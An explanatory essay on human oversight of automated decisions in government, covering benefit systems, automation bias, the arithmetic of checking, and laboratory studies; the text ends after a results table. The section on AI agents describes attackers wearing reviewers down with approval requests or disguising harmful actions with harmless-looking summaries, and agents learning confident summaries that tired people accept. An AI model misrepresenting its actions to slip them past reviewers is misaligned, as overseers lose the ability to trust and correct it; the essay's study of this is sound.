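# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions and Over-Reliance on Computers in Government and Security

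## What it means to remove the human from an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person watch what a computer decides or recommends, with the power to change it. Governments and armed forces use such computers to grant benefits, assess taxes, advise judges on bail, pick out travellers for a search and propose military targets. Much of this automation is older and simpler than artificial intelligence. Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s. In *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the Swedish National Audit Office counted 148 million decisions about people and companies at 13 agencies in 2019. Software made 121 million of them without an official's involvement, and none of the agencies used AI to do it.

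An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, that makes a decision about a person or event or produces a recommendation on which such a decision is based. The overseer is the person who is assigned to monitor the system's output and has at least formal power to change or stop it. The usual worry is that overseers, and the institutions around them, stop asking whether the computer is right, but they can also overrule it when it is right.

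### One claim, four arrangements

Estonia pays an unemployment insurance benefit to applicants who have registered as unemployed, have at least 12 months of insurance in the previous 36, and, generally, lost their last job involuntarily. State registers hold all three facts, because employers have to record the end of every job and the reason for it. Suppose a firm dismisses a worker, a clerk enters the dismissal as a resignation, and the worker then applies for the benefit.

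When an official decides alone, she looks up the entries, counts the months, reads "resigned" and writes a letter of refusal. She may telephone the applicant first and hear that the firm sacked him, or she may be busy and not bother.

A person who decides with a computer's advice does the same work as one who decides without it, but her screen also shows a suggestion to refuse. She still has to reach her own view, weighing the suggestion along with everything else.

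When a person approves the decision, the software reads the registers, applies the conditions and drafts the refusal. The official then opens the draft and confirms it or sends it back. According to the project description of Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*, some Swedish municipalities handle social assistance, the benefit of last resort, in roughly this way. A software "robot" does part of the investigation and proposes a decision, which social workers may then review.

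If no person is involved, the software sends the decision letter. *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration* (Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann, 2023) reports that Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund has automated its decisions to grant benefits since October 2019 and to refuse them since February 2023. The letter tells the dismissed worker how to challenge the decision, so the worker becomes the first person to check the clerk's entry.

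Zolkin and colleagues argue that a caseworker would add nothing here, because the law leaves no discretion and there is nothing to investigate. The register entries have legal force, and nothing the applicant says can change them within the procedure. This argument is convincing for counting months but less convincing for the reason a job ended. There, the software's decision is only as accurate as the employer's entry, and a telephone call could have exposed the mistake before the refusal went out.

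Engineers describe where a human overseer stands in relation to a "loop" of decision and action. An official who must confirm each draft letter is in the loop. An official who watches the day's refusals go out, and can halt them if the number jumps, is on the loop. If a letter takes effect before anyone acts, people are out of the loop.

### Three kinds of removal

The Estonian benefit is a case of formal removal: the procedure has no reviewer in it, and everybody can know that.

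Removal in effect is harder to see, because an official still signs but in practice approves whatever the system produces. This is called nominal oversight. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls the result "quasi-automation", in which people serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automatic process. In one of his cases, border searches, software combines airline booking records with other data, such as social media posts, to estimate how likely each passenger is to belong to some group of criminals. Officers may in theory ignore a name the software picks out, but Wagner argues that in practice they search, partly because the police need the result of every search to find out whether the software works. He also cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That figure describes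 the passport desk, however, and his evidence that officers follow every lead comes from conversations with people who know the field, so the case illustrates quasi-automation but does not establish how common it is.

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. The overseer has little time for each case, few qualifications for the task, and little support, including psychological support. She carries heavy legal liability, which suggests that her employer wants someone to blame. She has to adapt to the system more than it adapts to her. She cannot see all the relevant information, and she lacks the authority to change the outcome or rarely uses it.

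Poland's employment service showed several of these signs between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got, and advisers had the right to change the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the system, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overruling it.

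Even a conscientious official can be left out of a decision. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework makes job seekers complete tasks, such as attending appointments, in return for income support. Until 2022, the law said that the authorities "must" cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that an official would have to consider whether cancellation was the right response. For example, the person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The software, however, stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that officers still decided whether the excuse was good enough, and if they recorded a failure, the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The system cut off 964 people in this way between April 2022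 and July 2024. Every cancellation was unlawful because, although an official had handled each case, no one had made the decision that the law required.

When the human is only partly removed, software decides ordinary cases and refers the rest to staff. Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 in southern Sweden, handles social assistance this way. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* reports that new applicants meet a caseworker in person, then renew each month online, where software can make the decision. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) follows an application through the process. The applicant enters household, income and expenses on a web form. The software logs in to the case system as a caseworker would, copies in the figures, looks up other benefits on a national platform and checks that the applicant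 has a current plan for finding work. The applicant is notified of the decision by text message and email, and can appeal. The town reported that the software handled 85% of digital applications at least in part and 30% entirely. Complicated refusals still went to caseworkers, and staff asked for documents in about one application in ten.

Trelleborg's managers found grants much easier to program than refusals, which need reasons. Estonia also automated its grants more than three years before its refusals. Automating grants first protects applicants from a wrong refusal by a machine. However, the first errors to go unreviewed are then payments to people who should not have received them, and few recipients complain about those.

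Partial removal depends on the rule for referring cases to a human. A welfare system should refer a case when official records contradict the income a claimant declares, or when no documents record the claimant's hardship. But the EDPS warns that software can register high uncertainty and continue anyway if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over.

### Names for the errors

People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pilot using autopilot fails to notice that the aircraft is drifting from its altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan. People make commission errors when they act on a machine's wrong output, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist indicates that it is on fire. Both examples come from *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*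 (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). In a benefits office, an official makes an omission error by overlooking a duplicate claim that the software let through, and a commission error by confirming the mistaken refusal of our dismissed worker's claim.

Two habits cause such errors, and writers on the subject often treat them as one. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An official who opens one draft in fifty, when one in twenty is wrong and each wrong one costs a family its rent, is complacent even on a day when every draft is correct. Automation bias is giving a machine's output too much weight against other available evidence. The official who reads the dismissal letter in the file and still confirms "resigned" shows this bias, having checked the evidence but given it too little weight.

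Jovchevski and colleagues divide the bias into a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence within their reach, and a strong form, in which they consult it and follow the machine anyway. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy. He knows that the scoring system has little data on people who live from short-term jobs, but he accepts its "high risk" label because the system has usually been right. They concede that the weak form overlaps with complacency.

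Under their definition, following a wrong output counts as bias only if the overseer could reasonably have obtained the evidence against it. Where workload or design puts that evidence out of reach, oversight is nominal. The fault then lies with whoever arranged the work, and telling the official to be more vigilant will not help. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that it can be rational to defer to a system that reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot check in a reasonable time. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when following it would give better results. One example is a caseworker who once caught the software misreading a payslip and has since recalculated every claim by hand, introducing errors of her own.

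Three rates measure an overseer's work. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, and the overseer changes 60 decisions, correcting 30 errors and introducing 30 new ones. Her override rate, the share of all decisions she changes, is 6%. Her detection rate, the share of wrong decisions she corrects, is 60%. Her wrongful override rate, the share of correct decisions she makes wrong, is 30 in 950, or about 3%. There are still 50 wrong decisions, 20 that she missed and 30 that she introduced, though the 30 new errors affect different people.

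The override rate is the easiest of the three measures to collect and the least informative. Wagner treats an overseer who very rarely disagrees as probably lacking real agency. That is a fair inference when the system is poor, but if a system errs once in a thousand cases, a perfect overseer would also disagree only once in a thousand. Only the detection rate distinguishes that overseer from one who approves everything, and calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

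### Who relies on the machine

Operators get most of the attention, and they may follow a machine's recommendation to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable at predicting behaviour but still preferred to use them because a score reduced the personal and professional risk of the decision. Training about bias would not remove this motive.

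Managers rely on the machine indirectly, because they believe the operator is checking it. The EDPS points out that this belief can lead an organisation to put off proper testing. The operator may then assume that the department tested the software, while the department assumes that the operator will catch its faults. Something similar happened in Australia. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how far cancellations were automatic, that the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied, and that quality checks at two agencies missed the error.

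A court over-relies on a computer if it accepts a computer record as proof without asking how the record was produced. Sometimes this would be hard to establish. The Swedish National Audit Office, for example, found automated decisions that had no clear and readable documentation. Members of the public over-rely when they do not appeal because they assume that an official has looked at the letter they received. Institutional over-reliance occurs when an organisation, court or government treats a computer's output as correct without adequate means of finding out whether it is. This can happen even when the individuals who work there are alert.

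Removing the official therefore removes the risk that the official becomes complacent, but its effect on managers can vary. Managers who know that nobody checks the letters may test the software more thoroughly than managers who believe somebody does, or they may forget about the software.

### Two questions, and a case on each side

Whether removing the human is a good idea depends on two separate questions. The first is whether removal, be it formal, partial or in effect, makes people and institutions rely on the machine more than it merits. The second is whether the software, staff and appeals together then produce more or fewer errors. A fund may trust its software blindly and still send out fewer wrong letters than its clerks did, and a sceptical overseer may end the over-reliance but increase the number of errors.

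One argument for removing the human is speed. The Swedish audit looked closely at parental benefit, income tax and learner drivers' permits, and found that people got decisions faster. Administrative costs fell in all three, although the auditors could trace the saving to automation only for parental benefit. Another argument is consistency, because every case passes through the same automatic controls, whereas two clerks may read one rule differently, or treat a polite applicant better than a rude one. A Trelleborg caseworker told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that decisions no longer depended on emotions or on who was angry. Their study did not test whether the decisions were fairer, and they interviewed no applicants. A third argument is that people make mistakes in copying, counting and judgement, so a human check can add errors as well as remove them.

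None of this shows that the automated decisions are correct. The same Swedish auditors found that the agencies did far too little to check whether they were, and a wrongly coded rule repeats the same error in every case it applies to.

The best argument for keeping a person in the decision is that some cases are unusual. Estonia's Supreme Court dealt with one when it struck down permits that the country's Environmental Board had issued automatically. Nobody had programmed the system to consider the special requirements of a protected green area, where the law gave the Board broad discretion. The Estonian judge Ivo Pilving summarises the ruling in a set of slides, saying that authorities may automate standard decisions, even discretionary ones, but a human official must decide complex or atypical cases.

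The argument from accountability is that someone should have to answer for a refusal. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for involving a technology in a decision in a way that obscures one's own responsibility and keeps others from demanding an account. Having a named official makes this harder, but only if that official had real control. If an official has 12 seconds to decide and bears full liability, the public has someone to blame while the people who designed and bought the system escape scrutiny.

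Lastly, a person who sees the cases may notice that the machine has gone wrong. The Australian record is discouraging on this point, since officers worked inside the process for more than two years while the unlawful cancellations continued. The government has still decided to involve more people. According to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026), it announced A$44 million to repair the framework, most of it for human decision-makers to consider each recipient's circumstances.

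## Theory: why people stop checking a reliable machine, and when a check is worth having

Australia's plan to put more human decision-makers into its benefits framework will reduce errors only if the new staff keep checking the software after months in which it has nearly always been right, and are right more often than wrong when they overrule it. Engineers and psychologists have been explaining since the 1980s why people tend to stop checking, at first in chemical plants and cockpits. Whether overruling the software reduces errors can mostly be worked out with arithmetic.

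### What automation leaves for people to do

Most later writers start from the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator stands by for emergencies. Her central irony was that the more advanced the automatic system is, the more may depend on the operator.

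The argument begins with designers, who regard operators as unreliable and try to do without them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators are left with the other tasks, which nobody planned as a job, and also have to watch the computer and take over if it fails.

Taking over from a computer requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a beginner, and the swings then make it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was clumsy.

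Knowledge of the process fades too. People most easily recall what they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. She suspected that automation worked as well as it did because the people monitoring it had once run the plants by hand, and she expected their successors to lack that experience.

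Operators who control a process manually also keep a running mental picture of it, including what they expect it to do next and how they plan to respond. This picture takes time to form, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was going on. Someone who has to take over from a computer in a hurry has no time to prepare this way and must act on very little information.

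These losses all matter at the same moment, when a person has to take over from the machine. That happens when something has gone wrong, often something unusual, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But automation has given the operator less practice, and the emergency has made the workload heavier.

Like taking over from a machine, watching one is hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance research, published by Mackworth in 1950, showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody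 can check its decisions in real time. The operator is left with what Bainbridge called an impossible task, judging only whether a decision looks acceptable, with the same human judgement that the plant installed the computer to improve on.

She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. These remedies were expensive, and she concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people hardly ever step in, may need the most spending on training. This is a problem for a government that automates to save money. She thought the response to failures that unfold within seconds had to be automatic. If engineers could not make that response reliable and the possible damage was unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

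Bainbridge also described the opposite error, relying on the machine too little. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also reported an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

How much of this applies to government depends on the job. An officer supervising an air-defence system needs a running picture of the sky and may have seconds to act, much like Bainbridge's operator. A benefits official can open an unfamiliar file and spend an hour on it, so losing the running picture matters less to her, but losing knowledge matters just as much. Bainbridge observed that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Where software decides the simple renewals and caseworkers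 get the complicated refusals, as in Trelleborg, staff see fewer ordinary cases to compare with the unusual ones. Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a few studies of pilots and plant operators, and later researchers had to measure how much skill people lose.

### Why attention drifts

The half-hour limit applies to people whose only task is to watch. Overseers in government more often have too much to do, so a 2010 model by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey fits them better. It treats automation complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention.

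In this model, an overseer has more tasks than she can attend to properly. How much she neglects the machine depends on her disposition, her workload, and how reliable and consistent the machine has been. Tasks that only she can do, such as answering the telephone, draw her attention away from the machine, which seems to take care of itself. Usually nothing bad happens, so she learns that neglect is safe and neglects the machine a little more. When the machine visibly fails, she trusts it less and goes back to checking it, at least for a while.

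Inattention can produce both kinds of error, because an overseer who doesn't look at the evidence misses problems the machine failed to flag and follows its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey allow that people may look at contrary evidence without taking it in, so a log showing that an official opened a file doesn't prove that she checked it.

In an office, people can neglect checks for a long time because no alarm sounds when a letter is wrong. Suppose software drafts 50 letters a day and gets one in a hundred wrong. An official who opens every draft and recognises every error will find one every two working days. If she opens one draft in ten, she will find one about every four weeks, and if she opens one in fifty, about every five months. The less she checks, the more reliable the software seems to her, even though its error rate is the same.

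Drawing on laboratory measurements of detection rates, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly where people handle several tasks at once. By contrast, Bainbridge quotes an older observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when the load was light, but stepped in and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. A heavy workload may therefore increase reliance in some settings and interference in others, depending partly on what people think the computer can handle.

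### The control problem

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to grow complacent, rely on it too much or be too timid to contradict it. Researchers call this the "control problem". It arises because people can't follow the machine's reasoning as fast as it works, their attention wanders, they come to assume that it is infallible, and they lose the skills they would need to replace it. These causes reinforce one another. For example, an official who can't tell how the software arrived at a risk score has little basis for disputing it, and may find it easiest to assume that the score is right.

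Failing to check a machine is most dangerous when people have good reason to trust it but it still makes serious mistakes. An example is a car that steers itself well on most roads but needs the driver to watch for the exceptions. People stay on guard with a machine that is often wrong, and one that is almost never wrong does little harm if nobody is watching, which is why drivers do not supervise their automatic gearbox.

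An agency can wait until the software is nearly perfect before using it. It can also split a decision into parts, automate the parts that software handles almost perfectly, and leave the rest entirely to people. A stranger option is to use a tool so plainly fallible that staff treat it as one opinion among several. This makes sense only if the tool draws on information that people lack, and it becomes riskier as the tool improves and staff start to trust it.

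New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation handles about two million injury claims a year. Under a design it described in 2018, software accepts simple claims, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, and passes the rest to staff. The software cannot decline a claim, so a person makes every refusal.

In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) recommend that people and software pass a task back and forth when they are about equally good at it, because this keeps staff alert. Where one is clearly better, they recommend a sharp division of labour. If the software is better, staff "should be effectively barred from interfering with the machine's outputs", because their interference can make the results worse. This advice comes mainly from general research on people and machines. Zerilli and colleagues also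 searched reviews of AI in government but found surprisingly little about automation bias.

This is a case for full delegation, but the agency must know that the software is better, and at what. Software that outperforms caseworkers over a year's claims may still do worse than they do on applicants with unusual work histories. If the agency can recognise those applicants in advance, it can send them to a person. If it can't, a ban on overriding the software also prevents staff from correcting its mistakes in those cases.

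### Approval requests from AI agents

The control problem now also arises with AI agents, programs that choose and carry out the steps of a task themselves. An agent might ask its user's permission before each action, such as searching files, editing a record or sending a message. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these repeated requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving actions but stop paying attention to what they are approving.

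The users want the agent to finish their task, but they are also supposed to protect everyone from its mistakes, and these two jobs can conflict. To judge one request properly, they would need to keep track of the agent's plan, the tools it is using, what it has already done and what might go wrong next. The agent produces all this faster than they can read it, so they take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

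According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, identify reviewer fatigue as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down with requests or by giving a harmful action a harmless-looking summary. The difficulty grows when many agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents do more than people can review, and warns that an organisation can reach it long before any failure reveals it.

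Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people tire during a session and lose skill over months of use. Their evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the slogan suggests. It includes programmers' own accounts of tedium and early findings about people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay writers were using a machine to do their work rather than overseeing one, so the findings bear more directly on dependence than on oversight.

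Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and the user has to authorise the action while the task is still running. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. They concede that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that the same tired person has to read them, and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much.

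The most far-reaching objection is that well-designed agents will need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that perfect agents are unrealistic, partly because users want conflicting things, and that training agents on human approval can reward output that merely sounds good. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects perfection soon, but it doesn't rule out letting a reliable agent handle routine tasks unsupervised. Their own proposals include rules about what an agent may do without asking, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise warns that overseers who receive too many requests may approve them by rule of thumb.

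### When checking pays for the overseer

The explanations so far for why an overseer stops checking have been boredom, fatigue and misplaced trust. A fully alert and well-informed overseer might also stop, because checking takes more time and effort than it is worth to her.

Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, and d the chance that a check finds the error when there is one. L is the loss that the overseer herself suffers if an error gets through, such as a reprimand or a bad conscience, and c is the effort of a check, measured in the same units. Checking one output saves her L only if the output is wrong and she finds the error, so on average it saves her e × d × L. She gains by checking when

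e × d × L > c

Suppose she finds half the errors she looks for (d = 0.5), a missed error costs her 100 and a check costs 2. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, each check saves her 5 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves her 0.5 on average, and she does better by approving without looking. She stops checking when the error rate falls below 4%.

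The public may have much more at stake than the overseer. If a wrong refusal costs a family 2,000 in the same units, a check is worth making to the public whenever the error rate exceeds 0.2%. When a machine's error rate is between 0.2% and 4%, the overseer therefore has reason to skip checks that the public would want her to make. This holds even if she is diligent and knows how reliable the machine is, because she bears the whole cost of checking but only a small part of the cost of an error.

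A more accurate machine can then lead to more uncaught errors. At an error rate of 5%, she checks everything and finds half the errors, so 2,500 remain in 100,000 decisions. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 3%, she stops checking, and all 3,000 errors remain.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, obtain similar results from a fuller model. In it, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result. In their illustrative example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, and it gives the worker's effort 30% of the weight the worker does.

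Take a worker who is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes and for whom doing the task by hand takes effort valued at 2.5. Doing it by hand is worth 2 to the worker and 6.75 to the institution, while giving it to the AI unchecked is worth 3.1 to the worker and 4.9 to the institution. The worker therefore delegates, and the institution is worse off than before it bought the AI. With the AI available, a worker's value comes from checking the task rather than doing it. A worker who could find four in five of the AI's errors with little effort would delegate and check, which would be worth about 10 to the institution.

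In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers' behaviour changes suddenly. If a worker is even slightly better off giving one task to the AI than doing it by hand, the same is true of every similar task. A small improvement in the AI can therefore lead a worker to switch from doing all the work by hand to giving it all to the AI. A manager watching for a gradual decline in care may not see any before the switch.

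Paying for accuracy or punishing errors raises L, but the L needed to keep the overseer checking grows as the machine improves. In the example above, the loss from a missed error would have to exceed 400 at an error rate of 1%, and 4,000 at a rate of 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this difficulty is general. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as the error rate shrinks, so a tenfold drop in errors requires at least a tenfold rise in pay. More elaborate pay rules have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy, because a worker who copies a nearly perfect machine is also nearly perfect.

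Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for which the employer already knows the correct answer. If 5% of the drafts contained a planted error, and the overseer lost the same 100 for missing one, checking would save her at least 2.5 per draft however good the machine became. This works only if she can't tell the planted errors from real ones. A benefits office would also have to stop the letters with planted errors from going out.

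Punishment does nothing if the overseer has no means of finding errors. When d is zero, a check saves nothing, whatever the value of L. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against this "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation puts people with no real control into the process merely to absorb liability. Several of Wagner's signs of quasi-automation, such as too little time and missing information, describe the same situation.

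The incentive model leaves out professional pride and the sense of duty that makes some officials check even when nobody would blame them for not checking. It also leaves out the penalty for overruling a machine that was right. If managers forgive an official for errors she makes by following the software but not for errors she makes by overruling it, she has another reason to approve its recommendations.

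### When a check reduces errors

Even an overseer who checks every case may not reduce the number of errors, because she can also spoil decisions that were correct. Let f be the wrongful override rate, the share of correct outputs that she changes into errors. The machine gets a share e wrong, of which she misses 1 − d. It gets the remaining 1 − e right, of which she spoils f. The share of decisions that are wrong at the end is therefore

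final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without her it would be e. Her check reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more than she adds, which means

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The table applies this to 100,000 decisions by software with an error rate of 2%.

| Arrangement | Software's errors that remain | Errors the overseer adds | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
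| Overseer finds 50%, spoils 0.5% | 1,000 | 490 | 1,490 |
| Overseer finds 20%, spoils 0.5% | 1,600 | 490 | 2,090 |
| Overseer finds 50%, spoils 2% | 1,000 | 1,960 | 2,960 |

With no overseer, or with one who only signs what the software produces, there are 2,000 errors. A careful overseer reduces that total by 510. If complacency lowers her detection rate from a half to a fifth, her check slightly increases the total, even though she wrongly changes no more correct decisions than before. An overseer who distrusts the software may find as many of its errors as the careful one and still increase the total by almost half, because she changes so many correct decisions.

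The condition implies that the check helps if more than half of the overseer's changes are right. In the table, about two-thirds of the careful overseer's 1,490 changes are right, compared with 45% of the complacent overseer's and 34% of the distrustful overseer's. An agency can estimate this share by having experts review a sample of overridden cases, even if it doesn't know how often the software is wrong. The sample won't reveal the errors the overseer missed, but it will show whether the agency would do better without her changes.

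As software improves, the overseer must wrongly overturn fewer correct decisions if she is to reduce the total number of errors. If the software's error rate is 2% and she catches half the errors, she can overturn about 1% of the correct decisions before she does more harm than good. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, that limit falls to one in 2,000. She is also unlikely to keep catching half the errors, given what Parasuraman and Manzey say about reliable machines. Suppose the error rate halves to 1% and she becomes less vigilant, catching only a tenth of the errors while still overturning 0.5% of the correct decisions. Total errors per 100,000 decisions fall only from 1,490 to 1,395, while the software alone would have made 1,000.

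These numbers support part of what Zerilli and colleagues recommend. Once software is very good, a person with the power to change any of its decisions may well make things worse. But a caseworker who would get 5% of claims wrong by herself can still improve on software that gets 2% wrong, provided she catches some of its mistakes and leaves its other decisions alone. To find out whether staff should keep the power to intervene, an agency therefore has to compare the software alone with the software and its reviewer together, rather than with the reviewer alone.

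### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally. Suppose that the software's errors are all wrong refusals, the distrustful overseer's are all wrong payments, and a wrong refusal does ten units of harm while a wrong payment does one. The software alone then does 20,000 units of harm. With her, the harm is 10,000 from the refusals she missed and 1,960 from the payments she wrongly approved, so she reduces the harm by about 40% even though she increases the number of errors. The overseer's errors could also be the more harmful ones, as they would be if a commander stopped a missile defence system from shooting down a real missile.

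*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an analysis in NASA's archive, gives a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method uses how often failures occur, how likely the person and the machine each are to miss one or raise a false alarm, and the unequal costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. A government would find it hard to put a number on some of these costs, such as the harm of a family's lost rent.

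Checking also takes time. If each of the 100,000 reviews takes three minutes, staff spend 5,000 hours preventing 510 errors, or nearly ten hours per error. People whose decisions were already correct also have to wait. A department could instead spend those hours testing the software or answering the telephone.

Appeals can change the result. Suppose people appeal more readily when they believe a computer refused them, and appeals correct 40% of the software's 2,000 errors, leaving 1,200. If an official's signature makes people assume that somebody has looked at their case, appeals might correct only 15% of the 1,490 errors that the careful overseer leaves, and about 1,270 would remain. The check would then result in more errors than the software alone, even though the overseer made no extra mistakes. These percentages are illustrative, but an agency that measures errors only before appeal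 could wrongly conclude that the check helps.

An average detection rate can also hide a blind spot. An overseer who finds every typing error but never notices a misapplied law could have a respectable average, while claimants affected by the misapplied law would get no protection from her review. Such a blind spot is likely when she relies on the same information as the software. In the Estonian example, an official who checks the refusal against the register will see the same false "resigned" that the software read. Adding a second official doesn't necessarily help. Two reviewers who each miss half the errors would together miss a quarter if their mistakes were independent, but if they trust the same register, they may both miss the same half.

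Finally, the formula leaves out what managers can learn from overrides. When caseworkers suddenly start rejecting a certain kind of letter, someone may ask whether the last software update broke a rule. An overseer who adds a few errors might still be worth having if she reports the problem before thousands of wrong letters go out. But once she stops checking, the override rate falls, and the software appears to be improving. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when cases become more complex.

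Mitchell and colleagues also warn, without documenting a case, that the false signal could make the software worse. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train an AI system on them, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept.

An agency that removes the overseer loses the signal altogether and needs another source of information. It could have experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers. In a sample of 2,000, they would find about 40 errors if the software were wrong 2% of the time, and about 80 if its error rate had doubled.

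## Laboratory experiments on monitoring machines and taking their advice

Experimenters can count how many of a machine's mistakes an overseer corrects and how many of its correct decisions she changes to wrong ones, because they choose cases whose correct answers they know. Government offices can rarely do this, because nobody there knows which decisions are wrong. Experimenters can also have people do the same task without the machine, to find out which mistakes people would have made anyway.

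### Why people miss a steady machine's failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first study to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

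After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant accuracy caught far fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose accuracy kept changing. High accuracy alone cannot explain the difference, because some of the routines with constant accuracy performed poorly throughout.

This fits the earlier account of divided attention, since steering and fuel needed constant care and the machine seemed to be handling the rest. When the routine got worse every ten minutes, people kept having a reason to check the gauges. A steady routine gave them no such reason, and if it was also very accurate, it failed so seldom that they had little chance to discover they were checking too rarely.

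When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine was steady. This suggests that complacency comes more from competing demands than from laziness. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could keep watching a quiet display, so we cannot tell from them how well someone watching a single screen performs at the end of a shift.

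### Eighty students and an imperfect assistant

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick wanted to know whether people miss things because they have a machine or would have missed them anyway. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes their 1999 paper as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full results.

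Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. The flights contained 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

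The aid was right about 88 events. It gave no instruction for six, where the students could make omission errors, and a wrong instruction for another six, where they could make commission errors. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The figure for the last six events without the aid is derived from the other totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
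|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

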